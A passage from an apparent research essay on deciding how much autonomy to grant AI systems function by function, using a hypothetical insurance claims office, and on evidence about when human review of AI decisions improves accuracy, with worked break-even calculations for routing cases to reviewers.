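The system's capability determines the most it may be permitted to do on its own. Reviewers then assess the risk and, if it is too high, lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

Zheng and colleagues report two systems that the company holds one level below their ceiling. One repairs gaps in drilling data. Its components each rate C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and launch a repair, so the whole system rates C4. The company allows A3, with a person approving consequential repairs. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source and engineers can't remove wrongly sized equipment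 from the well.

The two cases show reviewers recording reasons, but they can't show that the method reduces harm, because Zheng and colleagues haven't evaluated it yet. The reasons are also not always clear-cut. Zheng and colleagues describe the data repairs as reversible, but warn that an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data downstream. A repair may be easy to undo only until another system has used the result.

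Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, but their proposed test could fail to distinguish the two. A tester first runs the agent without help. If it reaches a set success rate, it is rated level 5. If not, the tester gradually increases user involvement until it does, and the involvement needed determines the level. An agent could be rated level 3 because it isn't good enough to work alone, or because its developer built it to ask the user. The claims office would need to know which, since a better model would remove only the first reason.

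### Setting a level for each function

An office can combine these ideas into a short procedure:

1. Split the work into functions, and split those again by type of case if the model's accuracy differs between types.
2. Rate each function for severity, reversibility, time to react and ease of checking.
3. Set the highest level at which the system may perform the function.
4. Record the reason and the name of the person who decided.

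Severity covers how bad one error could be, who would be harmed, and how many people it could affect before anyone stops it. For reversibility, the office should write down what it would take to undo an error and when that stops being possible, since the word "reversible" alone specifies neither.

Time to react is the time between the system's action and the harm. Shneiderman's examples of systems that leave people no time to step in are airbags and pacemakers, which people have to control earlier, through careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. An output is easy to check if a reviewer can tell whether it is right without redoing the work. Ease of checking was one of the main differences between the two ExxonMobil systems.

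The four ratings should not be averaged, because three harmless ratings don't make up for a terrible fourth. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) applies this principle when it sorts agents into low, medium and high risk tiers. It scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, authority to act and how far harm could spread. An agent goes in the high tier if it works at Feng's observer level or has a single 3, even if its other eleven scores are 1 and its average is only 1.17. The scheme also uses the average to separate low from medium risk, but the average can never change the tier, because an agent counts as low-risk only if every score is 1.

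Such a tier helps in deciding how strictly to govern an agent, but it is too coarse for deciding what the agent may do alone. Access to regulated data scores 3, so if claims files count as regulated data, a tool that only reads them falls in the same tier as one that refuses claims. The office can keep the rule that the worst rating sets the tier, but apply it to each function separately.

It can then follow Zheng and colleagues, starting from the highest level of autonomy the model is capable of and stepping down until the responsible executive accepts the risk. The law may set a lower maximum. Safin and Balta point out that some rules reserve decisions for people, others restrict which data a system may use, and good ratings do not override either kind.

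### The claims office, function by function

Suppose that the insurer pays windscreen repairers directly and settles up with them every month. The ratings might then look like this, using Feng and colleagues' roles for the levels:

| Function | Severity of an error | Undoing it | Time to react | Checking it | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Low, but later steps inherit it | Easy until the office decides the claim | Usually days | Easy, against the scan | Observer |
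| Proposing a decision | Moderate, because a handler may follow it | Easy until someone acts on it | Usually days | Easy for windscreens, hard for water damage | Observer for windscreens, collaborator for water damage |
| Paying small windscreen claims | Low, and the insurer bears it | Easy, by deducting it from the next bill | One night, if the office holds payments | Easy, against the invoice | Observer |
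| Refusing a claim | High, and the policyholder bears it | Only if someone appeals or an audit finds it | Little, if repairs can't wait | Hard | Collaborator |

The model is allowed to read every document on its own because a handler can check a date or an amount against the scan in seconds. It can also propose decisions on windscreen claims on its own, since a proposal doesn't by itself pay or refuse a claim. On water damage, it is wrong on one claim in five, perhaps often because the file doesn't say whether a pipe burst or leaked for months. For these claims, the handler therefore works as a collaborator who can add or correct facts and have the model propose a new decision.

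Small windscreen payments are the best candidates for full automation. The model is right on 99% of windscreen claims, and the insurer can recover a mistaken payment from a repairer it deals with every month. Holding payments overnight, an application of Safin and Balta's write staging, gives staff time to cancel any that are wrong. People are unlikely to complain about money they shouldn't have received, so the office has to look for wrong payments itself. The size limit for automatic payments has to be calculated separately. All other payments need a handler's approval.

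Refusals have the strictest limits, even though the model is technically able to send them, because a wrong refusal may leave a family under a leaking ceiling and the office may never hear of it. The model may draft the letter, but the handler has to find the grounds for refusal in the file and can rewrite or discard the draft. If she were only an approver, she would receive a finished refusal and a button to approve it.

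The record for this last decision could be short:

> For refusals, the model's role is collaborator. It is able to draft and send them, but we don't let it send them because a wrong refusal can leave a home unrepaired, some policyholders never appeal, and the model is wrong on one water-damage claim in five. The head of claims made this decision. We should reconsider it if the model, its tools or the policy wording change.

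The written decision on autonomy states what the model can do and what it is allowed to do on its own, so that someone who later reads about a better model can see that accuracy was only one of the reasons for the limit.

### The dispute over levels

Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2013 that autonomy is not a single quantity, and that grading it hides how much people and machines depend on each other. Shneiderman quotes their warning that designers have "succumbed to myths of autonomy". He also quotes a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, called levels of autonomy an attractive but unproductive basis for planning development.

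The claims office illustrates their point. Suppose that reviewing a windscreen claim takes three minutes and a water-damage claim about fourteen and a half, which gives the average of six. If the model settled all 7,400 windscreen claims alone, a manager who relied on the average would expect the remaining 2,600 claims to need 260 hours of review a month, but they would need about 630. The handlers would also spend the whole day on difficult claims, with no easy ones in between. Changing the level for windscreen claims would therefore change the job of the people who handle water damage, even though the level for water damage stayed the same.

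In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want the field to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. Their concern also applies to the option-generation experiment, so the office should run its own trial before letting handlers and the model share a function.

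Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes people believe that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. Users of lifts and cameras benefit from heavy automation but still think of themselves as operating the device. His framework also has room for other combinations, such as high automation with low human control for airbags and the reverse for playing the piano. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the framework more strictly and treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem in general, using high-speed trading as its example.

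Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manual did not mention and which pilots had not learned to override. Excessive human control is also dangerous, which is why some railways use equipment that stops drivers from taking curves too fast. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) repeats both warnings and stresses that the right combination depends on the context. A claims office might let handlers overrule the model freely but block any payment above the policy limit, whoever tries to make it.

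The windscreen payments partly support Shneiderman. The model makes them on its own, yet a handler can cancel one overnight, correct the facts or take over the file, and a team leader can suspend payments altogether. Feng's observer level guarantees only the off switch, so the office would lose useful controls if it treated the definition as a complete design. Each payment still involves a trade-off, though, because it either waits for a person or doesn't. The office can give handlers the power to stop all 7,400 payments, but it can't have them check every one and still save the time.

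Bradshaw's and Shneiderman's criticisms of the levels also lead to different designs, so the levels have no single agreed replacement. Bradshaw and several colleagues have worked on designing machines as partners in joint activity. Shneiderman rejects this, saying that computers are not teammates or partners and should support what people do.

The best argument for levels is that someone can check them. An auditor can read the payment log to find out whether the model ever sent a refusal without a handler, which is easier than establishing whether people and machine are suitably interdependent. Feng and colleagues want to build on this with "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body would then test the agent and certify its maximum level with those tools in that setting. If either changed, the developer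 would have to renew the certificate. The proposal is untested and would depend on finding a way to measure levels.

Levels are therefore the right tool for recording permissions, because a permission has to be clear enough for someone to notice a breach. But they are poorly suited to designing the work, since the critics are right that a level specifies almost nothing about what a handler needs to see, how her other tasks change or how she takes over. The specification needs a maximum level for each function and a separate description of the controls and of the work that remains for people.

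### Common errors

Organisations often give a whole product one level. If the office called its entire system "level 4, approver", handlers would waste time approving every small windscreen payment and could approve refusals, which need more care, with one click. Risk tiers for whole agents encourage this mistake, as does Zheng and colleagues' practice of giving each application one permitted level. They do say that individual workflows in the field-report system could later move up separately.

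Others copy a level from the vendor's description. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading developers define "agent" differently. OpenAI emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, whereas Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Product names can also mislead. OpenAI called one of its agents Operator, but on Feng and colleagues' scale its user was a collaborator. Shneiderman criticises Tesla's name "Autopilot" for suggesting more capability than the system has. Even an accurate description of what the vendor built can't determine the permitted level, because that depends on what an error would do in this particular office.

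Appointing an approver without giving her the evidence to judge a decision can look like good practice, but it is an error. A handler who sees only "Refuse claim 4417?" and two buttons can't tell a right refusal from a wrong one. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" but leave open how to prevent it, and the controls they require for an approver don't include evidence about the decision. They also note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. Before the office counts a function as level 4, it should check that the approver has the documents, the policy clause and enough time to reach her own view. If she doesn't, the office should treat the function as level 5 and decide whether to permit it at that level.

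## What human review adds and what it costs

Requiring a handler to approve every refusal takes staff time and may or may not improve the decisions. Study results often seem to conflict because the studies compare different things. Many compare people who have an AI's help with people who have none, which helps an insurer judge whether the model is worth having. Far fewer compare the model plus reviewers with the model alone, which is the comparison an insurer needs if it already has the model and is deciding whether to keep paying for review.

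### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Researchers had also tested the AI alone for only 171 of the results, and across those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35).

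Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If handlers' individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a g of 0.53 would mean about two more correct claims in every 100, and a g of −0.35 would mean between one and two fewer.

The claims office would see both results if its handlers reached 93% with the model, which is better than their 92% without it but worse than the model's 94% alone.

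These averages can't predict what will happen in a particular office, because the experiments varied so much. I², which estimates the share of variation between results that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was about 93%. Part of that variation depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. AI improved people's work most where the AI alone outperformed people alone. In the same team's 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that someone who is worse than the model at a task is also bad at spotting its mistakes. If so, review will add less accuracy as models improve.

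The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies, yet its averages were similar (0.64 and −0.23). This makes the general pattern more credible, although the same researchers used much the same statistical method both times.

Dividing the work seems to help, since combinations did better in both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In a claims office, the model might read the documents while the handler rings the plumber. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

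The shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone is also less certain than the gain over people alone. It is based on 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks it from −0.35 to −0.20. Some of it may be an artefact, because taking the higher of two noisy scores slightly overestimates the better performance. The gain over people alone may also be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported bigger effects.

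AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, screening 15,495 records, reading the papers that passed and extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but with a sample that small, as many as one paper in ten could still contain errors. The two models might also make the same mistakes.

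Most experiments may understate what practised reviewers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. A typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten studies had conditions with such feedback. Among conditions where the AI explained its output, the human and AI together did better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (g = 0.30) and worse when they didn't (g = −0.31). The positive figure could be due to chance, and no study varied feedback by itself, so feedback may not be the cause. Claims handlers get plenty of practice but little feedback, because a policyholder who accepts a wrong refusal never tells them about it. An office that wants its reviewers to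 learn would have to audit decisions and show them the results.

### Staff who can overrule an algorithm

Zalando, a European fashion retailer, lets an algorithm set discounts, but its category managers can replace them with larger ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments in which the company blocked managers' changes for some products and applied them as usual for others. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

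A pilot covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the worst half of the managers' changes, based on a company forecast of profit margins with and without each change. Blocking these changes raised profit on the affected products by 237%. The percentage is probably so large because the managers' prices left little profit.

For 13 days, the main experiment blocked every price change that managers tried to make across about 650,000 products in eight countries. Revenue fell by 38% on the products they had tried to reprice, while profit showed no clear change. Blocking the better-rated half of the changes reduced profit. Blocking the worse-rated half seemed to increase it, but that estimate could be due to chance. Managers knew about new fashions that the algorithm had no data on, but they set the same discount in every country, while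 the algorithm could set a different one for each. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company should use its forecast to decide which overrides to accept.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports a similar result at a car-parts retailer, where merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones, perhaps because the tool had little historical data on newer products. Claims handlers might similarly add most after a change in policy wording or an unfamiliar kind of storm, and least on windscreen claims.

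Designers can also anticipate overrides and plan for them. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a large field experiment in warehouses where researchers predicted when packers would deviate from the algorithm's instructions, so the algorithm could account for those deviations.

Social workers in an American county got much better results with an algorithm. Teams of about five decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of 4,681 cases in which teams had access to a risk score for a random subset. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. Children in the cases with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

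The trial compared social workers who had a score with social workers who did not. Grimon and Mills also conclude that the workers with a score probably outperformed the score alone. They had to estimate this because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from letting the algorithm decide for a third group. The workers had information that the algorithm lacked, especially what the caller had just reported. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to changes in the family's circumstances, and they did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

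Together, these studies suggest that reviewers add accuracy mainly when they have information the algorithm lacks. For example, a handler who rings the plumber may learn that the pipe burst overnight, but if she only rereads the file the model has already processed, she can add only her judgement.

### Radiologists with AI

Radiologists usually look at the same image as the AI, so they often have little extra information. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, summarised in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent evidence, which is like counting two people who read the same newspaper report as separate witnesses.

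Other radiologists give AI too much weight. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and its 30% error rate was high, though not far above the claims model's 20% on water damage.

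Both habits appear in ordinary hospital work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The study measured agreement with the AI rather than accuracy, so the fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned when to rely on the AI or that they had stopped checking it carefully.

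When a doctor and an AI disagree, neither is nearly always right. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, found that the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. A hospital would therefore discard many correct readings if it always followed the AI, and even more if it always followed the doctor.

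A Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this method or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists find cancers.

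Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload with AI.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result therefore shows that screening with AI is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, which is what the trial was designed to test, but it doesn't confirm the headline that AI cuts interval cancers. The trial also can't show how the AI would perform alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

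Few other studies of AI in radiology are this strong. In the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, 18 of the 21 studies used existing images, only one was a randomised trial, and none measured patient outcomes.

Under the Swedish method, the claims office would still have one person look quickly at each ordinary claim, and would add a second reader for the riskiest. The trial didn't test removing people from ordinary claims altogether.

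### Algorithm aversion and the effect of a little control

Radiologists who give a good AI too little weight may show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015, finding that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a human forecaster. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an image classification experiment that tried to prevent this by telling workers in advance that the AI was right 85% of the time and might fail on images that people find easy. A claims office could give its handlers similar information, so that one absurd proposal doesn't make them dismiss the model on windscreen claims.

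In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were less averse to using an imperfect forecasting algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. How much they could change the forecasts made relatively little difference. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) similarly reports that participants handed pricing to an algorithm more often when they could override it.

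The finding doesn't transfer directly to decisions with only two options, because a handler can't adjust a refusal by 5%. She could adjust the amount of a payment within a limit. People who are willing to use an algorithm may still make bad changes to its output, as Zalando's worst-rated discounts show. A small limit would give handlers some control and reduce the damage from bad adjustments, but it would stop an experienced handler from correcting a payment that is far too low.

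Aversion isn't universal either. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The radiologists in the lung-scan study rejected the AI less as they got used to it. An office therefore can't assume its staff will distrust a new model, and a year later they may trust it too much.

Workload also affects whether people follow an algorithm. According to IESE Business School, managers at the fashion retailer Zara overrode an algorithm's price recommendations more often when they had too many to check. After Zara gave them clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. Some overrides may therefore have come from habit or haste, although following the tool more closely helps only when the tool is right.

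### What review does to output

Reviewers' time limits how much work an office can process, however fast the model is. If the claims office took on 15,000 claims a month because the model drafts proposals in seconds, it would need another 500 hours of review a month, or handlers would have to cut each review from six minutes to four. The shorter reviews would look like higher productivity until the office discovered the errors.

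A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, shows how review can use up part of the time AI saves. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. They compared a control group, who handled every chat themselves, with workers who supervised an AI agent on standard queries and took over when necessary.

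Chats that were suitable for the AI became 16.8% shorter. Repeat contacts about the same problem became no more frequent, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Total chat time fell by only 3.2%, because fewer than 6% of chats were suitable for the AI.

Wang and colleagues then compared the chats that the AI had handled with similar ones in the control group:

| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back | Rating |
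|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software handed over a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points, possibly by chance | −0.52 |

Workers could repair technical failures, but this took some time. They took longer to reply to frustrated customers, wrote them fewer messages and offered them fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats were already beyond saving, and that people should step in earlier.

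The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Wang and colleagues matched chats on 12 characteristics, but nobody can know which customers in the control group would have become frustrated with an AI. The study therefore compared frustrated customers with a more ordinary mix, who would probably have given better ratings anyway. The advice to intervene early is still reasonable. In the claims office, that would mean letting a handler add missing facts before the model drafts a refusal, so that she doesn't have to fix the case after an appeal.

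Supervising the AI also improved the chats it couldn't handle. They became slightly shorter and received slightly higher ratings, and workers switched away from them less often. Part of the benefit of automating easy cases may therefore come from better handling of hard ones.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who work with AI every day may gradually lose the skill they need to catch its errors. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews along with criticisms of it. The study looked at procedures that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after AI assistance became routine. The share in which they found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

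Critics point out that the patients differed before and after in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. If the doctors had lost skill, one would expect the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths to fall, but neither fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would come to depend on it. The fall in detection is worrying, but it can't establish that AI caused a loss of skill.

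Evidence from aviation is better established. Pilots who use automation largely keep their manual flying skills, but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Claims handling depends on similar kinds of judgement.

Margondai and colleagues also present contrary evidence. Two reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills. In a large meta-analysis, older adults who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But neither finding is strong evidence about professionals who stop practising a particular skill.

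The claims office could check for itself with little extra work. Each month, handlers could decide 100 ordinary claims before seeing the model's proposal, and an experienced colleague could later establish the right answers. One month's result would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so it would reveal only a large fall in handlers' accuracy. Over a year, the margin would shrink to about one and a half points. This would also give handlers some practice at deciding claims alone.

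### What average accuracy leaves out

Most of these studies evaluate review by an average, such as accuracy, profit or customer ratings, which does not distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose the claims office makes 300 wrong decisions a month with human review, ten of which refuse a valid claim. Without review it makes 200, but 150 of them refuse a valid claim. Accuracy is higher without review, at 98% instead of 97%, but 15 times as many policyholders go without money they are owed.

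Very rare errors are also hard to measure. If one claim in 10,000 leads to a disaster, such as a family staying in a house that is about to collapse, a random audit of 500 claims has only a 5% chance of including it. The office can't wait for audits to show whether reviewers prevent such disasters. It has to decide whether to review these claims based on how severe the harm could be, and calculate separately which other claims are worth a person's time.

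The child-protection trial measured severe harm directly. Access to the score reduced the number of children in the worst 1% on an index of harm, a group that includes more than half of all children with maltreatment confirmed in hospital. Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children at similar risk. When teams had the score, this gap nearly disappeared among low-risk children, though this result is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the social workers spared Hispanic and low-income families some investigations that the algorithm alone would have ordered.

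Accountability is another reason to involve a person, but only if she really makes the decision. A handler who approves and signs refusal letters without reading the files could explain the refusals no better than the bank staff Lee and colleagues interviewed.

Some people also want a human decision for its own sake, as participants in the Finnish study of public services did. The law may also entitle them to one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and in many cases lets that person ask for human intervention. An insurer may therefore have to involve a handler even where she makes the average decision slightly worse, and it should record that reason when it documents how much autonomy the system has.

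## Calculating which cases should go to a person

Where the law lets the insurer choose, the office can calculate which claims are worth a handler's time. It needs the model's error rate on a group of claims (*p*), the share of those errors that reviewers catch (*d*) and the share of correct decisions that they wrongly override (*w*).

Without review, the office gets a share *p* of the claims wrong. With review, it still makes the errors that reviewers miss, *p*(1 − *d*), and reviewers add errors by changing right proposals, (1 − *p*)*w*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

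*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*w* < *p*

which rearranges to

*p* > *w* / (*d* + *w*)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If the model is wrong less often than this, reviewers do more harm than good.

### A worked example

Suppose the office sorts its 10,000 claims by how likely the model is to be wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of the model's errors but wrongly change 2% of its correct proposals. Review then breaks even at a model error rate of 0.02 / 0.62, or 3.2%. These figures are invented.

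| Risk | Claims | Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 143 | 600 hours |
| Medium | 3,000 | 8% | 240 | 151 | 300 hours |
| High | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 134 | 100 hours |

With no review, the office makes 600 errors a month. Reviewing everything leaves 428 and takes 1,000 hours. Reviewing only the medium and high-risk claims leaves 345 and takes 400 hours.

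Reviewing everything is worse because of the low-risk claims. Reviewers catch 36 of the 60 errors in those claims but wrongly change about 119 of the 5,940 correct proposals. Reviewing them would take the office 600 hours and add a net 83 errors. Reviewing only the high-risk claims would take a tenth as long as full review and result in 434 errors, almost the same number.

The result depends heavily on the reviewers' detection rate. If it fell to 30%, perhaps because reviewers were rushed, 507 errors would remain after the same 400 hours of review. The break-even rate would rise to 6.25%, and the 300 hours spent on medium-risk claims would prevent 17 errors instead of 89. Reviewing every claim would leave 608 errors, more than with no review.

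*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar problem in American food assistance, where reviewers check payments that an AI flags. When the AI's flags supplemented ordinary review, 27 jurisdictions reached their error target if reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, and 24 did if reviewers corrected 60% of those errors. Failed corrections still took up review time.

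False overrides matter as much as missed errors. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), where AI models reviewed AI answers, a model checking its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of its correct answers, and accuracy didn't clearly improve. These wrong rejections did little damage only because the model usually gave the same correct answer again. A handler's override takes effect at once, so even if she caught every error, reversing 35% of correct proposals would add more errors than it removed if the model were wrong on less than 26% of claims.

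### Adding the cost of time and of different errors

So far the calculation has left out the cost of review and counted every error equally. Suppose a handler's time costs £30 an hour, so a six-minute review costs £3, and any error costs £200. The break-even rate becomes (*w* + *c*/*L*) / (*d* + *w*), where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of an error. It rises from 3.2% to 5.6%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile if the chance that the software is wrong exceeds *c*/*L* plus the chance that an error remains after review. With the office's figures, review is never worthwhile for an error costing £5 or less, even if the software is always wrong.

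A wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong payment. Suppose the office values a wrong refusal at £2,000 and a wrong payment at £200. When the model proposes a refusal, reviewers may prevent a £2,000 error and risk making a £200 one. When it proposes a payment, the stakes are the other way round. The general formula is

break-even rate = (*w* × cost of a wrong change + *c*) / (*d* × cost of a missed error + *w* × cost of a wrong change)

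| What the office counts | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Number of errors only | 3.2% |
| £200 for any error, £3 for a review | 5.6% |
| The same, with a detection rate of 30% | 10.9% |
| Proposed refusals: £2,000 if wrong, £200 for a wrong change | 0.6% |
| Proposed payments: £200 if wrong, £2,000 for a wrong change | 27% |

On these figures, the office should review every proposed refusal, including low-risk ones, and only the riskiest payments. A single handover threshold would be wrong for both. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds, so the system accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. But it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and their mistakes are the main reason not to review everything.

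The £2,000 figure is a judgement about how much the policyholder's loss matters, so the executive responsible for complaints should set it and check how much changing it moves the threshold.

Review time also varies. Water damage claims take much longer than six minutes to review, so the 100 hours is too low if they make up most of the high-risk claims. The office can also spend less time on some claims. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in financial statements. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lookups was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of statements contained an error. The reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, even though one lookup caught 32% of the errors and three caught 48%. All nine together caught every error. If people's checks work similarly,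 comparing the amount with the invoice might be worth doing on claims that don't justify a full review.

### When reviewers run out of time

An office with too few reviewers should start with the claims where an hour of review prevents the most errors. Reviewing high-risk claims prevents about 1.7 errors an hour, and reviewing medium-risk claims about 0.3. With 250 hours, the office should review all the high-risk claims and half the medium-risk ones, which leaves 390 errors. Some claims above the break-even rate then go without review because the reviewers' time prevents more errors on other claims.

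Monthly totals don't show what happens on a busy day. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose members check AI drafts while other work waits. A draft is worth reviewing only if its risk of error exceeds θ/(κ*K*), where θ is the cost of delaying everything else in the queue, κ is how quickly review finds errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that escapes. As the queue grows, θ and the threshold both rise. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. After a flood, sensible handlers might therefore check less just when more claims need checking.

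The same people also have to handle appeals caused by missed errors. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, including occasional long repairs. Tasks can still wait longer with AI, because a few long repairs delay everything behind them. This happens unless doing the tasks by hand would fill more than about 76% of the team's time. These results come from a mathematical model with assumed values, so the office would need to log its own review and appeal times to see whether they apply.

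*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) goes further by adjusting the threshold to the queue while the system is still learning how reliable the model is. Its algorithm sends a case to an expert if the expected cost of a model error exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of the resulting delay to later cases. In tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered each question before the next arrived, but it mattered when questions piled up.

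The algorithm also accounts for the fact that nobody finds out whether the model was right on a case it settled alone. If the first few results for some group of cases look good by luck, the office may stop reviewing that group and never learn of its mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system use the lowest plausible estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviewed cases. However, they assume that experts are always right, so their thresholds would send too many low-risk claims to handlers who make mistakes. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses the related problem of learning who is good at which cases while respecting each person's long-run workload.

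The claims office could raise the threshold for small payments as the queue grows. Refusals should wait for a handler however long the queue is, and the office should plan extra staff for storms.

### Methods for choosing the cases

The worked example assumes that the office can tell which claims are risky. The simplest way to identify them is selective prediction, in which the model keeps the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best threshold for a given penalty for abstaining.

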